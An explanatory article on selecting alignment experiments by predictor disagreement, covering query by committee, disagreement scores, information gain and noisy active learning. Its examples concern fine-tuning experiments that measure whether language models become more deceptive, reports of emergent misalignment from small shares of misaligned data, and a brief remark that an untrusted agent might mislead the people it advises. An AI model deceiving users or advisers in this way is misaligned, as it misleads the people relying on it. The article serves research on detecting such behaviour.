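# Using disagreement among predictors to choose which alignment experiments to run

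## Why alignment experiments have to be chosen

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of what researchers know about misbehaviour in current systems comes from alignment experiments, which test whether an AI system has some intended or unwanted behaviour, or whether a training method produces it. Researchers can think of far more experiments than they can run, so they have to choose. One way to choose is to have several predictors, human or artificial, give a probability for each possible result of each proposed experiment, and then run the experiments on which the predictors differ most. This idea and much of the evidence about it come from statistics and machine learning.

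In a common kind of alignment experiment, researchers take a language model that a company has already trained, fine-tune it (train it a little further on a small dataset), and measure whether it has become more deceptive. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran many such experiments in *Alignment Forecasting*. One of their datasets holds 1,000 answers to questions about journalism in which the assistant falsely claims to have done research. They asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. Every question had exactly one deceptive answer. The result is "yes" if the model picks the deceptive answers significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase is larger than the drift that harmless factual training data cause in the same model, and "no" otherwise.

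Forecasting needs a fixed rule of this sort, because a predictor can only put a probability on a result that someone has defined beforehand. But such a rule captures the behaviour that matters only indirectly. A model that picks the honest option in a quiz may still mislead a user over a long conversation. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used forecasts to help filter training data, their models often did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

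Training data with a narrow flaw can make a model misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. The size of this effect is hard to guess from the data, so reading a dataset is a poor substitute for running the experiment. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that mixing 1% misaligned examples into ordinary fine-tuning data cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's honesty score on the DeceptionBench test by 25%. The same share cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of about the same size, by only 8%.

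### What limits the number of experiments

If results vary this much from model to model, one experiment cannot stand in for similar ones, and the number of experiments worth running grows quickly. Chen, Lee and colleagues worked with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 unwanted behaviours, which makes 8,704 combinations. Adding behaviours is easier than adding models or datasets, because researchers can test one fine-tuned model for all 16. Fine-tuning took the most resources. They ran 154 of the 240 model-dataset pairs available for the training part of their benchmark. The datasets were small, and each model had a single training recipe. Varying the recipe or the random seed would multiply the number of combinations again.

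Experiments vary widely in how much computing time they need. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records of experiments that together took over 171,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or roughly 65 hours each. Those experiments tested ways of training and running models, with no particular focus on alignment, but an alignment experiment that needed a comparable training run would use about as much computing time. By contrast, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner allowed each attempt about 30 minutes of training on one chip. When attempts are that short, it is feasible to try nearly everything. Anthropic, the AI company that published the work, reports that its AI agents made more than 150 attempts to reduce deception in one small model, Gemma-2-2B. A rule for selecting experiments saves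 little computing time in such cases, but much more when each run occupies a cluster for days.

Expert time is the other constraint, and AI is changing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that proposing a fix, running the experiment and checking the outcome still depends on human researchers, whom they paid $150 an hour. An AI agent doing the same kind of work cost them about $4 an hour in model use, excluding the cost of the chips. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that there are far more good research directions than people to pursue them. They ran nine agents for a combined 800 hours on one alignment problem, at a cost of about $18,000.

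Cheap agents relieve the shortage of labour, but they also add to the list of experiments to try. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* starts from the premise that agents can already propose experiments faster than anyone can run them. Something similar seems to be happening across the sciences. More than 600 scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

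Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move to the design of good evaluations. If they are right, a rule for selecting experiments solves only part of the problem, because ranking experiments doesn't help if nobody trusts their measurements.

Researchers have always chosen experiments mostly by judgement, but alignment experts' judgements are not very consistent with one another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals and estimated that their preferences agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Discussion, together with keeping only strong preferences, raised the figure to 68%. Some of the disagreements came from misreading a proposal. Others were about how well a technique would work, which an experiment could settle.

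There is also some evidence that choosing experiments well saves computing time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave human experts and AI models the same eight AI research problems, the same budget of 40 chip-hours and the same coding agent to carry out their instructions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human attempt to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since everyone had the same coding agent, the difference came from which experiments they chose and what they concluded from them. Only part of this evidence concerns alignment, and the participants devised their experiments as they went, whereas a selection rule would pick from a list.

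### A selection rule in five steps

Forecasts can make the choice more systematic. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) argues that many promising ideas fail when tried, so research would go faster if researchers tried the better ones first, which requires predicting results without running the experiments. A language model can make a forecast in one or a few queries, but the paper found that the leading general-purpose models of the time did no better than random guessing at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. It hypothesised that a suitably built system could beat human experts. AlignmentForecastBench, which Chen, Lee and colleagues built from their fine-tuning runs, now tests forecasts of alignment results in particular.

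Choosing experiments by disagreement among predictors suits a team that wants to find out how models behave, since that team should avoid experiments whose results it can already predict. A team that wants a working method should instead use forecasts to find whatever is most likely to succeed, and try that first. If every predictor gives a training method a 95% chance of success, it belongs at the top of the list for the team that wants a working method and near the bottom for the team studying how models behave.

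The procedure is a loop:

1. List the candidates. Researchers write down a pool of possible experiments, each with a measurement and a rule for what counts as "yes".
2. Collect forecasts. Each predictor gives a probability for every possible result, before anyone runs the experiment and preferably without seeing the other forecasts. The predictors together form the committee.
3. Score. A formula turns the forecasts for each experiment into a single number, which is meant to be high where a result would teach the most.
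4. Run the best. The researchers carry out the highest-scoring experiment, or as many as the budget allows.
5. Update. They give more weight to the predictors that put a high probability on what actually happened, add any new ideas to the pool, and go round again.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. There are several formulas for it, and they can rank the same pool differently. Understanding them requires a few ideas from probability theory.

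### Probability, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

A probability here is a degree of belief. Someone who gives a "yes" result a probability of 0.9 is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn with nine red balls and one white. Probability can't mean long-run frequency here, because most of these experiments will be run once or never. Frequency still matters for judging a predictor. When a well-calibrated predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the result turns out to be "yes" about nine times in ten.

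Bayes' rule states how a degree of belief should change with evidence. Write T for a theory and r for a result. Then

P(T | r) = P(r | T) × P(T) / P(r)

P(T) is the prior, the belief in the theory before the experiment. P(r | T) is the likelihood, the probability of the result if the theory is true. P(r) is the probability of the result averaged over all the theories under consideration, each weighted by its prior. P(T | r) is the posterior, the belief in the theory given the result.

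Suppose two theories of fine-tuning are equally credible. If the first is true, a certain dataset has a 0.6 chance of making a model more deceptive; if the second is true, the chance is 0.2. The overall probability that the model becomes more deceptive is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If it does, belief in the first theory rises from 0.5 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If it doesn't, belief falls to 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. The fifth step of the loop uses the same arithmetic to reweight the members of a committee, treating each predictor as a theory.

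Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. The starting point is surprise: a result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a result with an even chance carries one bit and a result with a one-in-eight chance carries three. Entropy is the average surprise to expect. For an experiment that can only end in "yes" or "no", with probability p of "yes", it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

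The entropy is one bit at p = 0.5, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and zero when the result is certain. It falls slowly near 0.5 and faster towards certainty, with 0.97 bits at 0.6, 0.47 at 0.9 and 0.29 at 0.05. The same formula applies to beliefs about theories. In the example, uncertainty about which theory is true starts at one bit and drops to 0.81 bits after a "yes" or 0.92 after a "no".

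The entropy of a single forecast does not show where its uncertainty comes from. Suppose a dataset makes a model deceptive in half of all training runs, depending on the random order of the examples. A predictor who knows this will forecast a 0.5 probability of deception, and more research of the same kind will not improve the forecast. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the outcome. Suppose instead that the dataset either always or never has the effect, and nobody knows which. The right forecast is again 0.5, with the same entropy of one bit, but a single run would show which is true. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more evidence would reduce it. The line between the two kinds depends partly on which theories one is prepared to consider, since a finer theory might explain why some orders of examples do harm and others do not.

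### A predictor made of many theories

A single AI system could supply as many forecasts as a committee if it kept track of many theories at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would be non-agentic, meaning that it would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would give each theory a posterior probability. Its prior would favour short theories, halving a theory's starting probability for every additional bit needed to write it down. Its forecast for an experiment would be the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The spread of probability across the theories would indicate its epistemic uncertainty.

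For scientific research, the proposal describes a cycle much like the five-step loop. Data lead to competing theories, the system suggests experiments to distinguish them, humans perform or simulate the experiments, and the new data feed into the next round. Bengio and colleagues consider an experiment informative if its outcome is likely to reduce uncertainty about the theories, and they call this reduction information gain.

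Nobody could list every possible experiment, so a neural network would learn to generate them, with a higher chance of producing those expected to provide more information. Calculating the expected information gain from each experiment would be slow, so a second network would learn to estimate it from simulated cases. To create a case, the system picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory according to its current probability, and draws an outcome as if that theory were true. It then divides the outcome's probability under that theory by its average probability across all the theories. A large ratio means the outcome is strong evidence for the theory. A separate check would screen out dangerous or unethical experiments.

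Bengio and colleagues also want to apply this to AI safety. They ask whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, and whether any experiments could distinguish between some of the hypotheses involved. They would rather ask a system without goals, because an untrusted agent might mislead the people it advises. Their proposal does not work through an example of an alignment experiment. When it was written, the system it describes did not exist, and the methods it relies on for handling many theories had worked only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for a small network to generate.

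### Four experiments and one budget

A small invented example is enough to compare the scoring formulas. Four equally weighted predictors forecast the results of four fine-tuning experiments, where "yes" means that the model has become measurably more deceptive. The experiments all cost the same, and the budget covers only one.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor C | Predictor D | Average |
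|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Experiment 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The averages are of little help in choosing which experiment to run, because three of the four are identical. In Experiment 1, the predictors split into two groups that confidently expect opposite results. They split into the same groups in Experiment 4, but nobody is confident. All four agree that Experiment 2 could go either way, whether because the outcome is a matter of chance or because they all lack the same piece of knowledge. They also agree on Experiment 3, where they expect a "no". A "yes" there would be the most surprising result in the table, and they give it about a one in twenty chance.

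## Query by committee: asking where predictors disagree

Experiment 1 is the obvious one to run, because its result is bound to surprise half the committee. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) turned this intuition into an algorithm for a program that learns a rule for sorting inputs into two classes. The program can easily get inputs, but it has to ask a teacher for the correct class of each one. The theory in this section is about such programs. It applies to alignment experiments by analogy, with an input standing for an experiment that nobody has run yet and the teacher's answer standing for its result.

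The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Keep every candidate rule that fits all the answers so far. This set is the version space.
2. Draw an even number of rules from it at random. They are the committee.
3. Look through new inputs until one splits the committee in half.
4. Ask the teacher about that input.
5. Discard every rule that the answer contradicts, and start again with a new committee.

A question is most informative when the remaining rules split evenly on its answer. If a fraction F of them predict "yes", the answer provides H(F) bits on average, where H is the entropy, and this is largest at F = 0.5. Nobody can calculate F for complicated rules, but a committee gives a rough estimate of it. With a very large committee, each question halves the version space and yields one bit. The smallest committee has two members, and the learner asks a question whenever they disagree on the answer.

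### The high-low game

Seung and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a guessing game. The learner has to find a hidden threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It guesses a number and is told whether the guess is above or below the threshold. Finding the share of bad training examples that makes a model deceptive would be a similar problem, if there were a sharp tipping point and every run gave the right answer.

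Suppose the threshold is 0.62. The learner draws two guesses at random, 0.3 and 0.8, and considers asking about 0.5. Because 0.5 lies between the guesses, the learner asks, and is told that 0.5 is below the threshold. The threshold must therefore lie between 0.5 and 1. The learner draws two new guesses from this interval, 0.55 and 0.9. It skips the next candidate question, 0.2, because 0.2 is below both guesses. It then asks about 0.7, which lies between them, and is told that 0.7 is above the threshold. Only the values from 0.5 to 0.7 remain.

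We can measure the learner's progress by its chance of error when it picks a value at random from the remaining interval and uses it to answer a random new question. It will be wrong if the question falls between its pick and the true threshold. Two random points in an interval of length L are L/3 apart on average, so the chance of an error is L/3.

If the learner asks random questions instead, the interval has an average length of 2/(n + 2) after n questions, and the error is 2/(3(n + 2)), which falls roughly as 1/n. Progress slows because more and more questions fall outside the interval, where the learner already knows the answer. After 18 random questions, the interval is 0.1 long on average, so nine in ten further questions will fall outside it.

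With a committee of two, every query falls inside the interval. Queries are more likely near the middle, because a central point is more likely to separate two random guesses. Each answer leaves 60% of the interval on average, however short the interval has become, so the error after n queries is 0.6ⁿ/3. Always querying the exact midpoint would do a little better, at 0.5ⁿ/3.

| Questions asked | Error, random questions | Error, committee of two | Error, exact halving |
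|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.0020 | 0.00033 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.000012 | 0.0000003 |

In exchange for this saving, the learner has to look at more and more candidates to find one worth asking about, because a random candidate falls between the two guesses with probability L/3. When the interval is 0.001 long, it takes about 3,000. This is no problem when candidates take no effort to produce and check. But in a pool of alignment experiments, somebody has to write down every candidate and every predictor has to make a forecast for it, and the pool may run out of useful ones.

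Seung and colleagues also tried a harder problem, the perceptron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The error again fell exponentially in the long run. But until the number of answers exceeded the number of unknown weights, questions chosen by a committee of two did hardly better than random ones. An alignment team may have twenty results and a question with far more than twenty unknowns. If the analogy holds, such a team is still in the early stage, where choosing experiments by disagreement gains little.

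### The theorem of 1997

The high-low game is very simple, and the perceptron result relied on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) supplied a proof for the committee of two. If every question the committee asks, at any stage, yields at least g bits on average, the number of questions needed to push the error below ε grows roughly as (d/g) × log(1/ε). Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the candidate rules are by the largest number of inputs they can classify in every possible way. For a single threshold, d is 1.

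The proof uses information to limit the number of questions. Once a learner has seen enough random inputs, it can predict most of the answers, so the total information in m answers grows only as d × log m. Each of the committee's questions adds at least g bits, and together they can't provide more information than the m answers contain, so there are at most about (d/g) × log m questions. The committee's two members agree on all the other inputs. Agreement implies accuracy because the proof assumes that the true rule is a random draw from the same distribution as the members, which makes a member as likely to disagree with the truth as with the other member.

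The theorem assumes that the answers contain no noise, that the true rule is among the candidates, and that the committee members are random draws from the posterior. Freund and colleagues could relax the last assumption a little. If the learner starts from a wrong prior that understates the probability of any set of rules by at most a factor of λ, it needs only about 2 log λ extra questions. This bound does not cover a prior that gives the true rule zero probability. Real committees are much further from the random-draw assumption. Four researchers, or four language models with similar training data, are not draws from a posterior, and they can all be wrong together.

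Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem is of little use for planning how many questions to ask. In the high-low game, the bound for an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence is nearly 500 questions, whereas the committee of two needs about seven on average and random questioning needs about 65. The theorem does establish how the number of questions grows as the target gets stricter. Freund and colleagues also had to prove separately that a learning problem has a minimum yield g, and they did so only for perceptrons and a closely related geometric problem, where the yield is at least 0.672 bits per question.

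A learner that always picks the most informative question may never improve on some of its inputs. Suppose it has to find two hidden thresholds, each of which governs half of the inputs. A question about the midpoint of the first threshold's interval always yields one full bit, no matter how much the learner already knows about that threshold. The learner could therefore keep asking about the first threshold forever, and its error on the other half of the inputs would never fall. Query by committee avoids this because it draws candidates at random from the stream of inputs it will later have to classify, which includes inputs governed by each threshold.

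The five-step loop for alignment experiments lacks this safeguard, since it ranks a pool and runs the highest-ranked experiments. If half the pool consists of variations on one controversial dataset, the loop may spend the whole budget on those variations.

### Scoring disagreement between probabilities

Members of the original committee answer only "yes" or "no", so two of them either agree or don't. When members give probabilities, we need a score for how far apart they are, and three such scores are common.

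Vote entropy counts each forecast above 0.5 as a "yes" vote and each one below as a "no", then takes the entropy of the vote shares. Engelson and Dagan (1996), in *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*, used it to choose which sentences human annotators should label. They divided the entropy by the logarithm of the committee's size, which doesn't change the ranking.

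The variance of the forecasts is the average squared distance from the mean forecast. If the k members forecast p₁, …, pₖ and their mean is m, it is

variance = (1/k) × Σ (pᵢ − m)²

The average divergence from the mean forecast measures the same distances in bits. For one member it is

D(pᵢ, m) = pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/m) + (1 − pᵢ) log₂((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m))

and the score is the average over the members. McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, introduced it as a score for committees. With equally weighted members it is also the expected information gain about which member is right.

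Applied to the four experiments, the scores are:

| | Votes | Vote entropy (bits) | Variance | Average divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 2 yes, 2 no | 1 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Experiment 2 | all undecided | depends on how ties are broken | 0 | 0 |
| Experiment 3 | 4 no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Experiment 4 | 2 yes, 2 no | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Vote entropy ranks Experiments 1 and 4 equal because a vote doesn't record how confident the voter was. But by Bayes' rule, a "yes" in Experiment 1 raises the combined weight of predictors A and B from 50% to 90%, while a "yes" in Experiment 4 raises it only to 60%. The other two scores reflect this difference and put Experiment 1 far ahead. Vote entropy still makes sense for predictors who can only say "yes" or "no", or whose stated probabilities mean little.

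Variance and divergence agree here, but they can disagree when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. Suppose that, for a fifth experiment, two predictors give "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the other two give it 0.2. The variance is 0.009, slightly less than for Experiment 4, but the average divergence is 0.083 bits, nearly three times as much as for Experiment 4. A team looking for rare but serious misbehaviour would probably prefer to use divergence, because it cares a great deal about the difference between a one in a hundred chance and a one in five chance.

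All these scores differ from the simpler rule of running the experiment whose average forecast is closest to 0.5, which can't tell Experiments 1, 2 and 4 apart. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, illustrate the problem with a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. Applying the rule to a single model would keep selecting the coin for more tosses, however accurate the model's estimate of the odds, whereas a committee would stop selecting it after enough tosses because all its members would give nearly the same probability.

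This is the right treatment of Experiment 2 if its uncertainty is aleatoric. If the uncertainty is epistemic, running the experiment could improve the predictors, but neither variance nor divergence would show this.

### What disagreement proves

Disagreement has an exact relation to error, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived for groups of neural networks. It holds for any set of forecasts. Let y be the result, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Write each member's error as the sum of two distances, from the forecast to the mean and from the mean to the result:

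pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − m)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average over the members. The middle term disappears, because the distances from a mean add up to zero. Rearranged, what remains is

(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the members' forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. Krogh and Vedelsby call this variance the ambiguity of the group, and the equation is known as the ambiguity decomposition.

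If Experiment 1 comes out "yes", two members have a squared error of 0.01 and two have 0.81, which averages 0.41. The variance is 0.16, and the mean forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25:

0.25 = 0.41 − 0.16

If Experiment 3 comes out "yes", every member has a squared error of 0.9025, and so does the mean:

0.9025 = 0.9025 − 0

A squared error can't be negative, so the members' average squared error is never smaller than their variance. The algebra also works if y is the true chance of a "yes" instead of the result. Whatever the true chance is in Experiment 1, the members' average squared distance from it is at least 0.16, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.4 or more. In Experiment 4 the same reasoning guarantees only 0.1. So disagreement proves that some member is off, and by how much at least, before anyone runs the experiment. (The member may still be well calibrated and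 simply know less than the others.)

Agreement among predictors doesn't show that they are right. In Experiment 3, the variance is zero whether the four predictors are nearly right or completely wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby likewise note that low ambiguity among their networks doesn't imply low error.

Choosing training examples by ambiguity requires a further assumption, that a network learns most from the inputs on which its error is largest. In a test on a toy problem, five networks learned to imitate a square wave one example at a time, and each new example was the input with the highest ambiguity out of 800 random ones. The networks learned the curve better than they did from random examples, and the results varied less from run to run. The square wave had no noise, however, so a large error always meant there was something to learn.

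### When answers are noisy or no theory is right

Alignment experiments are rarely free of noise, because training involves chance and measurements are imperfect. In the high-low game, a single wrong answer is enough to stop the learner from finding the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.62 and the learner is wrongly told that 0.5 is above it. The learner discards every value over 0.5, including the true one. All later answers are correct, but they only move its guesses up towards 0.5. The committee ends in near-perfect agreement, with an error of 0.12 that more questions can't reduce.

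Random questions would have exposed the mistake, because some would have fallen between 0.5 and 0.62, and their answers would have contradicted it. The lecture slides *Active Learning* call active learning "noise-seeking" for a related reason. Its questions quickly move to the boundary between "yes" and "no", where answers are often least reliable.

Active learning can keep its exponential savings under moderate noise. Kääriäinen worked out in 2006 how noise affects the number of questions an active learner needs, and Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) summarise the results in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*. The savings survive if the best possible rule is among the candidates and each answer is wrong with a fixed probability safely below one half. The learner can, for instance, repeat each question and go with the majority answer. If a quarter of all runs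 give the wrong answer, the majority of nine runs is wrong less than 5% of the time. Each question then takes nine times as many runs, but the number of questions still grows only with log(1/ε).

The savings disappear when the noise can come arbitrarily close to a coin toss. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy give an example with only one possible question, so careful selection can't help. The true chance of a "yes" is either slightly above or slightly below one half, and the learner has to find out which. If the chance is either 0.55 or 0.45, it takes about 270 runs to get the right answer 95% of the time, and every halving of the gap quadruples that number.

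Misspecification, where none of the candidate hypotheses is true, causes the same problem even without noise. Kääriäinen showed that this can happen with only two candidate rules. For example, two theories of fine-tuning might make opposite predictions for every dataset, with neither true and each right for about half of them. A single result then no longer refutes either theory. To find out which one is right more often, researchers have to count successes over many datasets, and choosing the datasets by disagreement doesn't reduce the number needed. This case is probably closer to alignment research than the noise-free one, because nobody has a complete theory of what fine-tuning does to a model.

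How much an active learner can reduce the number of questions depends on how good the best available rule is. Suppose that rule is wrong on a fraction ν of all cases, and the learner wants its error rate to come within ε of that. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) reports Kääriäinen's proof that some problems force every active learner to ask at least on the order of (ν/ε)² questions. Choosing questions at random requires on the order of ν/ε² when ν is much larger than ε. If the best rule is wrong on 10% of cases and the learner wants to come within 1 percentage point, these expressions give 100 and 1,000. If it is wrong on 40%, they give 1,600 and 4,000. The expressions omit constants, so only the ratios are meaningful, and they show that the advantage of active learning shrinks as the best rule gets worse.

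For methods that ask where hypotheses disagree, the advantage also depends on the disagreement coefficient, usually written θ, which Hanneke introduced in 2007. Its definition starts with all the rules that differ from the best one on less than a fraction r of the cases. The share of cases on which at least one of these rules differs from the best one is then divided by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio for any r of at least ν + ε. A small coefficient means good rules disagree only within a small region, where the learner can concentrate its questions.

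In the high-low game, rules that differ from the truth on less than a fraction r of cases have thresholds within r of the true one. Together they differ from the truth on a stretch of length 2r, so the coefficient is 2. At the other extreme is a pool of 1,000 datasets of which at most one makes models deceptive, and nobody knows which. Each theory of the form "only dataset 317 does it" differs from "none does" on a single case, but together the theories differ from it on all 1,000. If the learner needs to be accurate down to a single case, the coefficient is 1,000, and the only way to be sure is to try every dataset. Hanneke's *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) gives a geometric version, in which the learner looks for a rectangle that may be arbitrarily small, the answer is "no" every time, and the region of disagreement never shrinks. Searches for rare misbehaviour may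 well have this structure.

Dasgupta and colleagues designed an algorithm that tolerates noise by not discarding a rule because of one contradictory answer. For each new input, it considers the rules that say "yes" and the rules that say "no", and finds the one in each group that best fits the past answers. If one fits much worse than the other, the algorithm infers the answer from the better one. Otherwise it asks. It asks on the order of θ × d × (log²(1/ε) + (ν/ε)²) questions, apart from smaller factors. For a fixed θ and d, this matches Kääriäinen's limit in its dependence on ν/ε.

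In their tests on a threshold problem with 10,000 inputs, the saving in questions depended on where the noise was. When they flipped 10% or 20% of the answers at random, the algorithm still asked exponentially fewer questions than there were inputs. When they concentrated the noise around the threshold, the saving was only polynomial. Alignment experiments might resemble the second case if results vary most from run to run when a dataset is only just harmful enough to have an effect.

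Active learning can still help when the disagreement coefficient is large. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) notes that the popular algorithms based on the coefficient are inefficient on some inputs. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) settled a question that had been open for about two decades. It showed that when no hypothesis is perfect, the best active algorithm needs fewer answers than random sampling for every set of hypotheses. The main term in the number of answers is smaller by a factor proportional to ν and no longer includes the coefficient. This result holds for a new algorithm designed for the purpose, and it doesn't guarantee that running the experiments with the highest disagreement scores will do better than choosing at random. Hanneke's earlier survey mentions applications in which active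 learning methods did worse than random selection.

A learner can also get around the lower bounds by declining to answer. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy count each refusal as 0.49 errors, slightly less than the 0.5 that a random guess would average. As long as the disagreement coefficient stays bounded, this small difference restores exponential savings, even when every hypothesis is false. The learner no longer has to ask hundreds of questions about cases that are nearly coin tosses. An alignment team could do something similar by recording an experiment as too close to call after a few runs with different seeds, and using the rest of its budget on other experiments.

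## Expected information gain: separating ignorance from chance

The average divergence from the mean forecast, one of the scores in the last section, also measures how much a team can expect to learn from an experiment. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging a planned experiment by how much its result is expected to reduce the researchers' uncertainty, measured by entropy. This expected reduction is called the expected information gain. For decades it was too hard to compute in most real problems, as Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk recount in *Optimal experimental design* (2024), but better algorithms and faster computers have made it practical.

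### Two formulas for the same number

Let T be what the researchers want to know, such as which of several theories is true. Their uncertainty is H(T) before the experiment and H(T | r) after a result r. They don't know the result in advance, so they average over all the possible ones:

gain = H(T) − Σ P(r) × H(T | r)

In the earlier example of two theories of fine-tuning, with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2, the uncertainty about which theory is right starts at one bit. After the result, it averages 0.4 × 0.811 + 0.6 × 0.918 = 0.875 bits, so the expected gain is 0.125 bits.

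Entropy is an average of logarithms, so we can also write the gain as the average, over theories and results, of

log₂ [P(T | r) / P(T)]

This is the number of doublings by which the result raises belief in the true theory. By Bayes' rule, P(T | r) / P(T) is equal to P(r | T) / P(r). Making that substitution and splitting the logarithm in two gives

gain = H(R) − Σ P(T) × H(R | T)

where H(R) is the uncertainty about the result itself. In the example, the average forecast of 0.4 has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The two theories' own forecasts have entropies of 0.971 and 0.722, which average 0.846. The difference is again 0.125 bits.

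To apply this to a committee, let each theory be "this predictor is right". If the members' forecasts are pᵢ, their weights wᵢ and the weighted average forecast m, then

gain = H(m) − Σ wᵢ H(pᵢ)

Expected information gain is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the members' forecasts. Entropy is strictly concave, so this difference is zero when all members make the same forecast and positive otherwise. It therefore measures their disagreement. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) includes a proof that the difference equals the members' average divergence from the averaged forecast.

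For the four experiments, the formula gives:

| | Entropy of the average forecast | Average entropy of the forecasts | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Experiment 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |
| Experiment 4 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |

Experiments 1, 2 and 4 each have one bit of total uncertainty. In Experiment 2, knowing which predictor is right would remove none of it, because every predictor gives each of the two outcomes a 50% probability. In Experiment 1, it would remove more than half.

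Unreliable measurement lowers the expected gain. If the deception test in Experiment 1 gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, a predictor who puts the chance of real deception at 0.9 should forecast a "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore become 0.7 and 0.3, and the expected gain drops from 0.531 to 0.119 bits. Predictors need to forecast the test's result, taking into account the chance that it is wrong.

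### BALD

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár et al., 2011) brought the formula based on forecasts into machine learning and named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. The hypotheses in BALD are the possible settings of a model's parameters, and each setting predicts the answer to every question.

They preferred this formula for practical reasons. Lindley's original version requires updating the beliefs for every possible answer to every candidate question, which means 2,000 updates for 1,000 yes/no questions. It also requires the entropy of beliefs about the parameters, which is hard to estimate when there are many parameters. The formula based on forecasts needs only the current beliefs and the entropy of a yes/no answer.

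Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other methods, including random choice. One artificial dataset had a block of noisy examples on the boundary between the two classes. A rule that picked the example with the highest total entropy did badly on this dataset because it kept picking noisy examples. Query by committee with simple votes also did badly. On average across all their classification datasets, BALD needed fewer examples than any other method to reach the same accuracy.

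On several real datasets, however, the total-entropy rule did as well as BALD. Houlsby and colleagues take this as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. If all the candidates are equally noisy, subtracting the noise doesn't change their ranking. An alignment team gains from the subtraction when some of its experiments are much noisier than others.

Many researchers also use the two parts of the formula as general measures of uncertainty, calling the average entropy of the forecasts aleatoric and the remainder epistemic. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) argues that fixing a hypothesis removes all ignorance about hypotheses, so any remaining uncertainty must come from chance.

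Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether these measures are suitable. One of their objections, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises it, is that the epistemic part is not at its maximum under complete ignorance. For example, the formula gives 0.28 bits to a very large committee whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as if nobody knew anything about the odds. It gives a full bit to a committee with half its members at 0 and half at 1, although those members have narrowed the odds down to two possibilities.

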